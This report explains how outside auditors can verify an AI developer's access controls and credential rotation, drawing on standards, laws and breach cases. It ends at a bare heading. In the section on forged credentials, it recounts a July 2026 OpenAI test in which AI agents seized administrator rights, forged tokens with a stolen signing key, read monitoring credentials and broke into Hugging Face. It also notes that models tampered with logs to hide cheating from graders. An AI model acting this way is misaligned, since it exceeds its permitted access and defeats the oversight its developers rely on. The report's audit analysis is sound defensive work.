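# External auditing of AI developers' access controls and credential rotation

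## What an audit of credential changes has to establish

In an external audit of credential changes, a party independent of an AI developer examines how the developer creates, replaces and withdraws the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to its systems. The developer usually claims that it changes these credentials only through its approved procedure. Outsiders have reason to care whether that is true, because a few of the credentials would let whoever holds them copy a model, replace it, or switch off the systems that monitor it. Much of the method comes from ordinary IT auditing. The hard part is establishing that no changes were made outside the procedure.

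### Credentials, and the systems that issue them

A credential is anything that proves an identity or grants access to a system, such as a password, an API key (a string that one program sends to another in place of a password), a token, a certificate or a cryptographic key. This is a broad use of the word, and the US standards institute NIST publishes both a broad and a narrow sense. NIST's *credential*, an entry in its online glossary, starts from evidence of a person's right to authority. The *Glossary* for NIST's digital identity guidelines uses the word only for the record that ties an identity to the thing a person logs in with, and calls the password or device itself an authenticator. Engineers who use the narrow sense could therefore give an auditor an honest list of "credentials" that omits every API key.

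A credential's secret is the part that must stay hidden for the credential to be safe, such as a bank card's PIN. NIST defines a long-term secret as one that lets a thief impersonate its owner until someone resets it. Rotation means replacing a secret with a new one and withdrawing the old one, as a bank does when it replaces a stolen card and cancels the original. Revocation is the withdrawal alone, as when a hotel deactivates a key card at checkout. Microsoft's *Secrets lifecycle management*, a guide for software engineers, gives two occasions for rotation: when time has passed, because secrets tend to become well known, and in an emergency, when the team is fairly sure that someone has discovered one.

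Some keys can create other credentials. A signing key is like the machine that encodes a hotel's key cards. Anyone who steals it can make a card for any room, so cancelling existing cards won't keep them out. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI used a recovered signing key to produce a new administrator token. Developers can keep such keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that creates and uses keys without letting them out in readable form. The chip on a bank card works similarly, computing a reply to the shop's terminal with a key that never leaves the chip. An HSM stops a thief from copying the key, but someone with permission to use the device can still sign something they shouldn't.

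An identity provider is a central login service that other systems rely on to confirm who a user is. When someone clicks "Sign in with Google" on a shopping site, for example, Google checks the password and sends the shop confirmation that the login succeeded. A company may use one such service to control access to its code, cloud accounts and stored models, so the service's administrators can in effect create credentials for any of them.

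A secrets vault stores secrets, releases them to the people and programs with permission to use them, and records each release. HashiCorp sells vault software, and its *5 best practices for secrets management* observes that many teams never get beyond static secrets, which change only when someone rotates them by hand. It recommends dynamic secrets, which the vault generates on request with an expiry time. When a vault issues ten thousand credentials that each last an hour, a person approves the rule for issuing them rather than each credential, so an auditor should scrutinize edits to that rule.

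### Which credentials bear on safety

An AI developer may have many thousands of credentials, but most of them, such as the login to a travel-booking site, are not relevant to safety. A credential is safety-relevant if it lets its holder copy, alter or deploy a model, stop a run, or change the monitoring, safeguards or logs. The account's label and its owner's seniority do not affect this classification.

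Copying is the best-studied of these powers. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that encode what it can do. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimated that anyone with the weights of such a model could run it for less than half a cent per 750 words or so. A thief also needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. Those prices are two years old, but running a model is probably still far cheaper than training one. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence* notes that RAND's catalogue of 38 routes to the weights includes both the compromise of existing credentials and attacks on the access control system itself. An intruder who attacks the access control system can make a credential change, by having the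 system issue him a new key, instead of stealing an existing one.

RAND considered only theft and set aside the model's integrity and availability, which matter at least as much for safety. Anyone with write access to the stored weights can replace a model with a version whose refusals have been trained out. Someone with a deployment credential can release a model to customers before testing is finished. Someone who controls the monitoring can mute an alert or disable a filter, and someone who controls the logs can remove the evidence. Stopping a run is often the safe thing to do, but an intruder with that power could halt a safety test. An unauthorized revocation can also do as much damage as an unauthorized key, since an intruder could revoke the credentials of the staff responsible for halting a run that has gone wrong.

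Signing keys, administrator accounts on the identity provider, and the right to edit the vault's rules also grant these powers, but indirectly. An auditor who lists only the accounts that can read the weights will miss them all.

The definition does not cover know-how leaked through conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the techniques and know-how behind a model, unlike its weights, are not a single digital object, and that some of them can leak in a brief conversation. A clean credential audit provides almost no evidence about such leaks.

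### A sanctioned change from start to finish

Suppose a deployment system uses a token to load a model onto customer-facing servers, and the token is due for rotation. An engineer first files a request that names the token and gives the reason and time for the rotation. A second person, who has authority over the system, reviews and approves the request. Under a rule called separation of duties, the person who approves a change cannot be the one who carries it out. The rule is meant to prevent any one person from issuing a credential alone, whether out of dishonesty or fatigue.

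The engineer then makes the change while logged in under her own name, because a shared account such as "admin" would leave no record of which person made it. (If software rotates the token on a schedule, the change is logged under the job's identity, and the approval applies to the schedule.) The ticketing system keeps the request and the approval, and the deployment system separately logs the creation of the new token. Finally, the engineer revokes the old token and checks that it no longer grants access. A change that has gone through all these steps is a sanctioned change. Procedures usually also allow emergency access, for example during a breach, in which staff act first and someone reviews their actions afterwards. An emergency change is sanctioned only if that review takes place.

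Withdrawal of the old credential can come well after the other steps of a rotation, sometimes for good reasons. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes a case in which malware in a common open-source library reached two employees' devices. Those employees had access to code repositories containing the certificates that computers use to check that an app really comes from OpenAI. The company announced on 13 May that it was replacing the certificates, but it set 12 June as the date for fully revoking the old macOS one, because immediate revocation could have led macOS to block new downloads and first launches of existing apps. macOS by default blocks apps that have not passed a platform check called notarization, so in the meantime OpenAI worked to stop new notarization under the old certificate. It also reviewed past notarizations for any it did not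 expect and undertook to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw malicious activity. It reported finding no misuse.

An auditor who checked only for the new certificate in May would have recorded the rotation as complete while the old certificate was still valid. Whether the month in which both were valid deviated from the procedure depends on whether the procedure allowed an overlap and who agreed to it.

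### Neighbouring kinds of check

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a system or organisation. It defines an audit as a systematic examination of evidence by a qualified party, which can involve both. Testing a developer's claim that credentials change "only through our procedure" is mostly verification. But according to the paper, verifying a trivial claim has limited value. If the procedure lets administrators approve their own requests, a developer can follow it exactly and still have no meaningful control over its keys. So the auditor also has to assess the procedure against an outside standard.

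Internal and external audits may examine the same tickets and logs. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as reporting directly to the board and having, by design, unrestricted access to the company's information. The company may hire an outside firm to do its internal audit. An audit is external when the auditor is independent of the developer and reaches a conclusion that people outside the company can rely on. However, an external auditor tends to see only what the developer agrees to show.

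In a penetration test, hired attackers try to break in. If they succeed, they have shown that a way in existed that week, but the test reveals little about whether anyone approved a new administrator account last March. A model evaluation is even less relevant to credential changes, because it tests the model's behaviour, for instance whether it can help with a cyberattack. Gomez and colleagues observe that controls on the model's behaviour offer no protection against theft of the weights. They class access controls and logging as system-level matters, where the skills of ordinary IT auditors transfer well. In late 2025 they judged that outside assurance at frontier developers consisted largely of model evaluations and security certificates, with little evidence that it covered company-wide organisational controls.

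### Five claims inside one

"We changed safety-relevant credentials only through our sanctioned procedure" bundles together five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The list of credentials and changes is complete.
2. Someone with the authority to do so approved every change.
3. Each approval was genuine.
4. Nobody has altered the record since.
5. The old credentials no longer work.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, the auditor may find a ticket and an approval for every change on the list, but if an engineer created a second token without recording it, the list is incomplete and the auditor can't tell from the tickets. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and treat it as the core challenge of verification at high levels of assurance.

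An auditor needs separate evidence that an approval is genuine, because the system can record only which account gave it. Someone with the approver's stolen password, or with malware on the approver's laptop, can produce an approval that looks the same as a real one. NIST describes one countermeasure, a login step that requires a deliberate act such as pressing a button, so that malware on the machine cannot complete it without the person's knowledge. Even an approval the manager really gave does not authorize the change if it was given a week later or for a different change.

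The audit relies on the record of changes for nearly everything else, but some of the credentials under audit can be used to alter that record. An administrator who can edit the logs can make an unsanctioned change and then remove the evidence. A ticket marked "closed" shows that somebody meant to revoke the old credentials, but not that they were revoked. Even a successful revocation may leave sessions open. In the TanStack case, OpenAI revoked user sessions as well as rotating credentials.

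A developer can fairly easily show that a procedure exists by handing over the document and letting the auditor follow one change from request to revocation, which auditors call a walkthrough. To show that the procedure worked all year (its operating effectiveness), the auditor has to test many changes, often a sample, spread over the period. Even then, the tests cover only changes that left a record, so on their own they can't establish that credentials were changed only through the procedure.

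The developer claims that every credential change that took place was sanctioned. Testing the records can show, at best, that every recorded change was sanctioned. The auditor also needs to know that every change was recorded, and no inspection of the records, however thorough, can establish that. Suppose the records hold 500 changes and the auditor finds all 500 in order. The results would be the same if someone had made a 501st change at night from an administrator's console and never recorded it. Finding that change, however, would prove that the records are incomplete.

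A clean audit cannot prove that no rogue key exists, though the public may well think it does. Brundage and colleagues call this mismatch the "expectations gap". People believe that an audit guarantees, for example, the absence of fraud, when auditors work under a more limited mandate.

Brundage and colleagues list request tickets, approval emails, system logs, interviews and signed statements from management among the materials for auditors. Tickets and approvals come from the approved process, and people who bypass that process do not file them. Auditors have to look for evidence of those people's changes elsewhere, chiefly in the systems that accept the credentials. An auditor can start from a key that works today and ask for the matching ticket. This check can reveal some unapproved changes, but it will not find a key that someone created in March, used once and deleted in April, unless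 a log that the person could not tamper with recorded it.

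## How credentials come to be changed outside the procedure

Intruders change credentials outside the approved procedure, but so do staff, usually to save time. Some of the worst failures involve a required change that nobody made. The evidence an auditor can find afterwards depends heavily on what happened, and a forged token or a missed rotation leaves no record in the tickets.

### Changes by staff and their scripts

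Suppose a model fails to load late on a Friday because a token has expired. An administrator creates a new token directly in the console, means to file the ticket on Monday, and forgets. Nobody requested or approved the change, so if the developer claims that someone with authority approved every change, the claim is false. If the developer compiles its list of changes from tickets, the list will omit this one. The system that issued the token will normally have logged it under the administrator's name, so an auditor who compares that log with the tickets will find an entry without a matching ticket.

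Emergency access is harder to judge because the procedure permits it. During an outage, an engineer might log in with an emergency account, create two keys and restore service. The system logs the use of the account, and the auditor should find a review dated soon afterwards. If there is none, the two keys are as unsanctioned as the Friday token. Even when there is a review, the approval may not be genuine. A manager who signs off forty emergencies in one afternoon has probably not considered any of them. None of the three cases below depended on emergency access, and companies have little reason to publish their missing reviews, so it is hard to say how common they are.

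When a script changes credentials, the approval covers a task, such as renewing a deployment token every night, but the script's account may have permission to do much more, including creating administrator accounts. Anything the account does beyond the task is unapproved, whether the cause is a bug, an engineer's edit or an intruder who has taken over the account. The log will include these changes, but under the script's name and among many routine entries.

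In 2023, Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other companies' websites, had an account for an outside work-management application with administrative access to Jira, which Cloudflare used to track bugs. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Cloudflare's own report by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, describes how an intruder obtained the application's credentials. On 16 November the intruder used them to create a user who looked like an ordinary employee, and added that user to several groups to keep access if Cloudflare shut the application's account. A work-management application has no obvious reason to create employee accounts, so anyone who read the log entry would have had reason to question it.

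Many companies also keep their change requests and approvals in Jira. An intruder with administrative control of such a system might be able to write the approval as well as make the change. That would defeat the claims that approvals are genuine and that nobody has altered the record. At Cloudflare, the intruder read 36 tickets, some about secret rotation, but Prince and colleagues mention no tampering.

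### Forged credentials

If an intruder with a stolen signing key signs a token on his own computer, the system that normally issues tokens has no record of it. The only trace is in the systems that accept the token, where it looks like a valid login. The developer's list of credentials is then missing one that works and that nobody approved. If the token carries administrator rights, its holder may also be able to alter the record.

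AI agents forged a token in this way at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that it meant to be isolated, with some safeguards switched off so that it could measure what the models were capable of. The agents could reach an internal store of software packages, and many of the test workloads logged in to it with one shared credential. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents gained administrator rights over the store on 26 June and created two administrator accounts nine minutes apart. (The report's main text mentions one account, but its table of events lists both.)

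The next day, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about network scanning. Responders traced the scanning to the test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Responders found evidence of an unauthorized account only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic had made the store unavailable. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

Cyber tests resumed on 7 July with a rebuilt store. On 13 July, agents stole the store's token-signing key and used it to sign themselves an administrator token. Half an hour later, they used the token to list the store's users and permissions. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running a different internal model found the key material where the earlier agents had left it and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI points out that these agents did not need to keep a hidden foothold in the store, because they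 could make a new administrator credential at any time.

An alert about unusual identity-related activity reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC that day. By mid-afternoon the agents had read 956 secrets from a cloud secrets vault, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, which are safety-relevant by any reading of the definition. At 16:48 an agent created another administrator account, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the tests.

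Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI's table of events gives creation dates for only three administrator accounts, so at least 19 of the 22 have no published date. An auditor would want all 22 dates, because without an account's creation date they cannot tell how long it was live or which logged actions it might have been used for.

The agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about Hugging Face credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already rotated two of them, which helped the two companies work out that they were probably investigating the same incident. The clean-up went beyond those two credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company revoked and rotated the affected credentials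 and began a broader precautionary rotation.

Nearly all of the detail about OpenAI's credentials comes from OpenAI, although it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research assessed the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's evidence on whether the record survived intact is mixed. It found that models in such tests sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read, but an administrator of the package store might have had access to other records.

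### Rotations that did not happen

A missed rotation leaves no unauthorized change for an auditor to find. Every change in the year's records may be in order while a key that should have been retired still works. The claim that old credentials no longer work is then false, and an auditor can show this from the key's age and the fact that systems still accept it.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, describes a serious example. Microsoft used separate signing keys for consumer and business logins. It had automated rotation of the business keys, but staff still rotated the consumer keys by hand and infrequently. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys altogether. It had intended to retire one of them, created in 2016, in March 2021,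 but delayed its removal. Microsoft also had no automatic system for alerting the responsible teams to the age of active keys.

The 2016 key still worked in May 2023, when a hacking group that the Board links to the Chinese government was using it to sign tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let the tokens open business mailboxes too. The group got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

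The US State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion on 15 June, and the department's own custom alert fired the next day. That alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft disabled the key later in June, but when the Board finished its review nine months later, the company still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key, and had no logs of the theft. In September 2023 Microsoft had published a probable explanation. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of the explanation, but took six months to correct it. An auditor given such an explanation should ask for the records that support it.

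Microsoft had stopped changing its consumer signing keys, so until intruders began signing their own tokens, it could perhaps have said truthfully that it changed the keys only through its procedure. An auditor who tests such a claim therefore also has to check which rotations were due in the period and whether they happened. If the developer suspended a rotation, the auditor needs to see who agreed to that, why and until when.

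Teams have a real reason to put rotation off, because a botched rotation can take down a service that customers are using, while a missed one usually causes no trouble that day. *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* (2022), a study of practitioners' advice, cites an error in secret rotation that took Microsoft's Azure cloud down for 14 hours in 2021. This may or may not be the outage that led Microsoft to stop rotating, which the Board does not identify.

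Cloudflare's lapse was much smaller. In October 2023 an intruder broke into Okta, Cloudflare's identity provider, and obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare tried to rotate all of them but missed four out of thousands: one service token and three service accounts, including the work-management account. Staff had left these unchanged because they mistakenly believed nobody used them. Revoking them would have disrupted nothing if that had been true. The intruder began trying the four credentials on 14 November. After removing the intruder, Cloudflare rotated all of its more than 5,000 production credentials.

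Missing four credentials out of thousands is a good completion rate, but an auditor checking a sample would probably not have caught them. Cloudflare gives no exact total. If 2,000 credentials had leaked, a random sample of 60 would have had about an 11% chance of including at least one of the four. To find them reliably, the auditor would have had to compare the full list of leaked credentials with the list of rotated ones.

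### How long leaked secrets keep working

A secret should be rotated as soon as it leaks. The OpenAI agents depended on leaked secrets that their owners had not replaced. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and passed them to the others.

The best-known figure on how long such secrets last comes from GitGuardian, a vendor that retested secrets it had found in public code on GitHub and confirmed as valid in 2022. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) reports that 64% of them still worked, compared with 77% of secrets found in 2025. *Secrets Sprawl Statistics 2026* (Cankurt, 2026) dates the retest to January 2026. A year earlier, GitGuardian had put the share for the 2022 group at 70%, according to Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later*. If the two tests are comparable, only about one in twelve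 of the secrets that still worked at the earlier test stopped working during that year.

GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits from alarming numbers. Its figure also covers only secrets it can test. GitGuardian says that for about 46% of critical secrets, the issuing service offers no way to check whether they still work.

*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), an academic study, found something similar by a different method. The researchers scanned about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, which had been publicly exposed for an average of 12 months. They then emailed the sites' owners. Two weeks later, 865 credentials (49%) still worked, and after 172 days, 660 (38%) did.

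These numbers don't confirm GitGuardian's 64%, since the credentials were on web pages rather than in code, and the researchers had tried to warn the owners. The 12-month average probably overstates how long a typical leak lasts, because the scan counted only keys that still worked and missed any that owners had revoked quickly. But more than a third of the keys still worked nearly six months after the researchers emailed their owners, though some of the warnings may have gone to spam.

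Some developers know about a leak and still leave the secret valid. In interviews for *Pushed by Accident* (2022), ten developers who had leaked secrets said they had revoked or replaced them, and three had done neither. Others had deleted the secret from their code. The repository keeps earlier versions of the code, so the secret remains in those, and even if developers delete it from every version, it still works for anyone who has already copied it.

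Most of the secrets in these studies probably protect far less than an AI developer's signing keys do, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a frontier developer leaves a leaked key active. They are still a good reason not to assume that an owner who knows about a leak has revoked the secret. The auditor should ask for evidence that the old secret no longer works.

### What an auditor could have noticed, and when

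In all three cases, someone with the right records could have seen the problem before the company did. The table gives the earliest date each problem was visible in principle.

| Case | Record to examine | What stood out | Visible from | Noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The package store's administrator accounts | Two accounts with no request or approval | 26 June 2026 | 5 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Tokens in use, compared with tokens issued | An administrator token that the store never issued | 13 July 2026 | After the alert of 19 July 2026 |
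| Microsoft | Ages of active signing keys | A 2016 key past its retirement date | April 2021 | June 2023 |
| Microsoft | Tokens in use, compared with tokens issued | Tokens that Microsoft never issued | May 2023 | 26 June 2023, after a customer's warning |
| Cloudflare | Leaked credentials, compared with rotated ones | Four with no rotation | Late October 2023 | After the alert of 23 November 2023 |
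| Cloudflare | New user accounts and their creators | An employee account that an application created | 16 November 2023 | 23 November 2023 |

Anyone who listed the package store's administrators on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders were already looking into the scanning alert, would have found both accounts a day after the agents created them. Spotting a forged token takes more preparation, because the issuing system must have kept a record of every genuine one. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that, where possible, Google gives each credential a unique identifier at issue and stores it in a database, so that a credential missing from the database can't be Google's. Microsoft's system accepted tokens without such a check. An auditor there could not have identified the forgeries, but could have reported that the system gave nobody a way to identify them.

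The timing of an audit also matters. The unauthorized accounts at OpenAI and Cloudflare went unnoticed for nine and seven days respectively, so an annual audit would almost certainly have come too late to prevent anything. The auditor might still have found the log entries recording the accounts' creation, if the logs had survived. The Board heard that the Microsoft intrusion may have started before the published date of 15 May, because that date was based on logs that Microsoft kept for only 30 days. The Board recommends keeping the logs around a signing key for as long as the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

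Microsoft's old key is the only problem here that a yearly audit could have caught in time. The key was more than two years past its retirement date when the intruders are first known to have used it. Two annual audits would have fallen in that period, and in either one the auditor could have found the key by asking when the oldest signing key still in use was created.

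## Choosing the rules to audit against and the systems to cover

Microsoft's 2016 signing key was overdue because Microsoft had set a date for retiring it. Without that date, an auditor could have reported that the key was old, but not that it broke a rule. The rules an auditor measures against are called the audit's criteria, and the developer's own procedure supplies only some of them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company against its stated policies, the applicable regulations and industry best practice. They also want auditors to be able to set their own criteria, not just check the approach the company has chosen. This matters for credential changes because most published standards leave the details to the company.

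### What general security standards require

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, measured against criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' body. One criterion, CC8.1, reproduced in Cyberday's *CC8.1*, requires a company to authorize, document, test and approve changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. Credentials are not on that list, so a developer could defensibly treat a new token either as a change to infrastructure or as routine operation that needs no change ticket.

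CC6.2 requires a company to authorize new users before issuing them credentials, and to remove those credentials when the authorization ends. CC6.3 requires it to grant, modify and remove access according to people's roles, with separation of duties in mind. Both fit an employee's login better than a token that one program presents to another, so a developer's service tokens can go untested under both CC6 and CC8. The auditor should establish in writing, before testing starts, that creating, rotating or revoking a safety-relevant credential counts as a change under CC8.

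Each criterion comes with more concrete "points of focus". Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* highlights one that bars people from approving or testing their own work, and Hicomply (2023) notes that CC8.1 also calls for a process for emergency changes. But Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls need not address every point, as long as they materially meet the criteria. In *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, Colby (2023) points out that the criteria don't define the controls either. Two developers can therefore both have clean SOC 2 reports even if only one requires a second person to approve a new signing key. To tell them apart, a reader has to look at the list of controls the accountants tested.

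ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, is similarly open. Its annex of controls requires a company to provision, review, modify and remove access rights according to the company's own policy. Other controls require "a management process" for passwords and other login secrets, and rules on cryptography, including key management. A company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in its statement of applicability. An auditor who wants to rely on an ISO certificate should ask for that statement, because the certificate alone doesn't show which controls the company left out.

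The US government's catalogue of controls, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), goes into more detail. Its usual name is SP 800-53, and NIST last updated it in August 2025. Three of its controls bear directly on credentials:

- **AC-2, on accounts.** In the text that STIGViewer's *Account Management* reproduces, an organisation must require approvals for requests to create accounts. It must also "create, enable, modify, disable, and remove accounts" according to rules that it sets, and monitor their use.
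- **IA-5, on authenticators.** STIGViewer's *Authenticator Management* shows that these include passwords, certificates and cryptographic devices. The organisation has to change them after a period it sets or when certain events occur.
- **SC-12, on cryptographic keys.** The organisation has to manage keys according to its own requirements for generating, distributing, storing, accessing and destroying them.

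NIST leaves blanks in all three for the organisation to fill in, including who approves an account and how long a password lasts. A developer that names the requester's own team as the approver meets the wording of AC-2, but the control is weak. The auditor therefore needs to see the completed text and judge the choices in it.

The edition of a rule also matters. According to Open Security Architecture, the current revision of IA-5 added a requirement to specify which events trigger a credential change. CSF Tools' *IA-5* still shows the previous revision's wording. An auditor who copied criteria from that page would have no basis for faulting a developer that never listed a suspected leak as a reason to rotate credentials.

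### Rules written for AI developers

The best match for this kind of audit is the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The guidelines explain how to test companies against the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. They cover the credentials of both staff and software, including training jobs. They call for an inventory that distinguishes human users, service accounts and AI agents, and for separation of duties between the people who develop, train, deploy and monitor models.

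The guidelines are much stricter about cryptographic keys than about API keys and tokens. For cryptographic keys, the auditor reviews rotation logs that identify who acted, when, and on which systems. The key management system must also record every change in a key's status. For the tokens used to serve models or fetch data, the auditor only has to check that a rotation policy exists, so a developer could pass without following its policy. Since a stolen token can be as useful to an intruder as a stolen cryptographic key, an auditor would do better to apply the stricter tests to both.

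Two other passages need repair before an auditor can use them. One makes key revocations subject to "logging and/or approval mechanisms", so an unapproved revocation would pass if the system logged it. An intruder who revoked the credentials of the staff responsible for stopping a run might leave such a log entry. The other passage, the control on AI agents, restricts them to the tools they need, but its audit steps concern training on users' data and the removal of users' records. Those steps would not have led an auditor to the administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents created.

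With those gaps in mind, an auditor can combine the strictest usable rule for each kind of change:

| Change | Rule to adopt | Taken from |
|---|---|---|
| Creating an account | Someone with authority approves the request | STIGViewer's text of AC-2 |
| Putting a new key into use | A formal authorization comes before activation | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Rotating a key | Only authorized staff can start it, and they need approval | Cloud Security Alliance |
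| Revoking a key | The log has a time and links the revocation to its cause | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Acting through a shared account | Each person first logs in individually | NIST |
| Approving any change | Nobody approves their own work | Wolf & Company |
| Making an emergency change | Late approval is acceptable only in a true emergency, and someone closes the exception | Cloud Security Alliance |

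RAND's security levels for model weights, which run from SL1 to SL5, describe the attackers that a developer could withstand. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on models that developers use internally, quotes the definitions. A system at SL3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders. One at SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, and one at SL5 can likely stop most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions. In the author's own judgement, frontier developers are at roughly SL3. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 suggests that this rating is too high for the company's test systems.

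A security level does not specify who must approve a new key, so an auditor can't test a sample of changes against it. It does help the auditor decide how demanding to be. For example, a developer that claims SL3 claims to withstand insiders, which is inconsistent with letting one administrator create and approve a signing key alone.

The developers' own safety frameworks cover this subject in less detail. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safety and security controls during development for models that have reached, or are forecast to reach, its "Critical" capability threshold, even if nobody outside the company will use them. According to the essay, the details of those measures are vague or missing, and Anthropic deserves more credit for publishing specifics. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a control that lets only approved programs run, and limits on how much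 data can leave its network. Both make the weights harder to steal, but neither is a rule about issuing or withdrawing credentials. An auditor will usually have to look for such rules in the developer's internal procedures, which outsiders can't read.

### What the law adds

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses credentials most directly. Developers who sign this voluntary code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They commit to strong identity and access management, to authorizing only the people and software that need access to a model's parameters, and to auditing that access at least every six months. The Code also provides for independent outside review of security. An audit every six months would find a forgotten administrator account but could miss a token created and deleted between audits.

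California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that keep insiders and outsiders from modifying or transferring unreleased model weights without authorization. This requirement clearly covers credentials that can copy or alter those weights, but it may not cover a credential that can only mute an alert. SB 53 does not require an independent audit, but it makes developers answerable for departing from their published frameworks. A promise about key management would therefore carry more legal weight in the framework than in an internal manual. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows SB 53.

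Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, but whether an auditor tests any credential changes depends on the audit's criteria and scope. Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal more with who does the checking. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have had the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors with rules on their conduct. Neither approach provides a test of whether someone properly approved a new administrator account.

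The White House accord of September 2026 also deals more with whether oversight exists than with what it should include. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a developer that signed it and gave its auditor a narrow brief would face no legal penalty under it.

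An auditor can cite the Code and SB 53 on access to model weights, while the Illinois bill concerns the audit itself. The auditor still has to rely on the technical standards for the details of approval, rotation and revocation.

### Whether to rotate on a schedule

NIST's advice on rotation differs for passwords and cryptographic keys. Its current digital identity guidelines tell organisations not to require periodic password changes, and to force a change only when there is evidence of compromise. Its guidance on cryptographic keys, SP 800-57, gives each type of key a limited lifetime, or cryptoperiod, and suggests one to three years for a private signing key. A developer would be misusing NIST's guidance if it cited the password advice to avoid rotating its keys, as would an auditor who cited the key guidance to insist on monthly password changes.

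The case against scheduled password changes is that people who have to choose a new password every 90 days tend to alter the old one slightly, for example by raising the number at the end. A thief who has the old password can then guess the new one, so the changes annoy staff for little benefit. This argument doesn't apply to keys that a computer generates at random, because having the old key doesn't help a thief guess the new one.

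The argument for rotating keys and tokens on a schedule is that nobody may notice a theft. Microsoft never found out how its key was stolen, and rotating only on evidence of compromise would not have protected it until a customer saw the intrusion. If a developer replaces an API key every 90 days and a thief copies it at a random moment, the thief has an average of 45 days to use it. If the developer never replaces the key, the thief can use it until somebody notices.

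Regular rotation is also practice for emergencies. A team that replaces a key every year has to know which systems use it. At Cloudflare, a routine rotation before the leak might have shown staff that the credentials they thought were unused were still in use.

Scheduled rotation has drawbacks. Each rotation risks an outage and adds a change that someone must approve and an auditor may have to test. It also doesn't stop an intruder who can obtain the new credential. Replacing the administrator tokens in OpenAI's package store every hour would not have removed the agents, because they held the signing key and could make new tokens. Replacing that key would have stopped them from making more.

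Short-lived credentials reduce the work of rotation because software issues and expires them automatically. A thief who steals a one-hour token can use it for about half an hour on average. But the system that issues the tokens then becomes the main thing to protect, and if it fails, programs throughout the company may lose access at once. The long-lived key that the system uses to issue tokens still needs a set lifetime.

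Read literally, the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines contradict themselves on temporary credentials. They tell auditors to check that training pipelines use temporary credentials for sensitive data, but also that automated pipelines don't generate "unmanaged or temporary credentials". The sensible reading is probably that a pipeline may receive temporary credentials from a vault that records them, but may not create its own outside any inventory. An auditor should agree on that reading with the developer in advance, or the same token could count as good practice in one test and a deviation in another.

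The right criterion therefore depends on the credential. For a person's password, the auditor checks that the developer changed it after any sign of compromise. For a signing key, the developer should have a retirement date and a reason for choosing it. The Alliance's guidelines refer to a "calculated cryptoperiod", so the auditor can ask to see the calculation. NIST's suggested range ends at three years, but Microsoft set a retirement date for its 2016 key that was later than that. An auditor who tested only whether Microsoft kept to its own date would have missed this.

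Rotating a long-lived API key on a schedule is a reasonable second best until the developer can replace the key with short-lived tokens. For those tokens, the auditor tests the maximum lifetime and whether the developer promptly removes the underlying permission when a job ends or an employee leaves, because otherwise the same program can request a new token an hour later.

### Production or research systems

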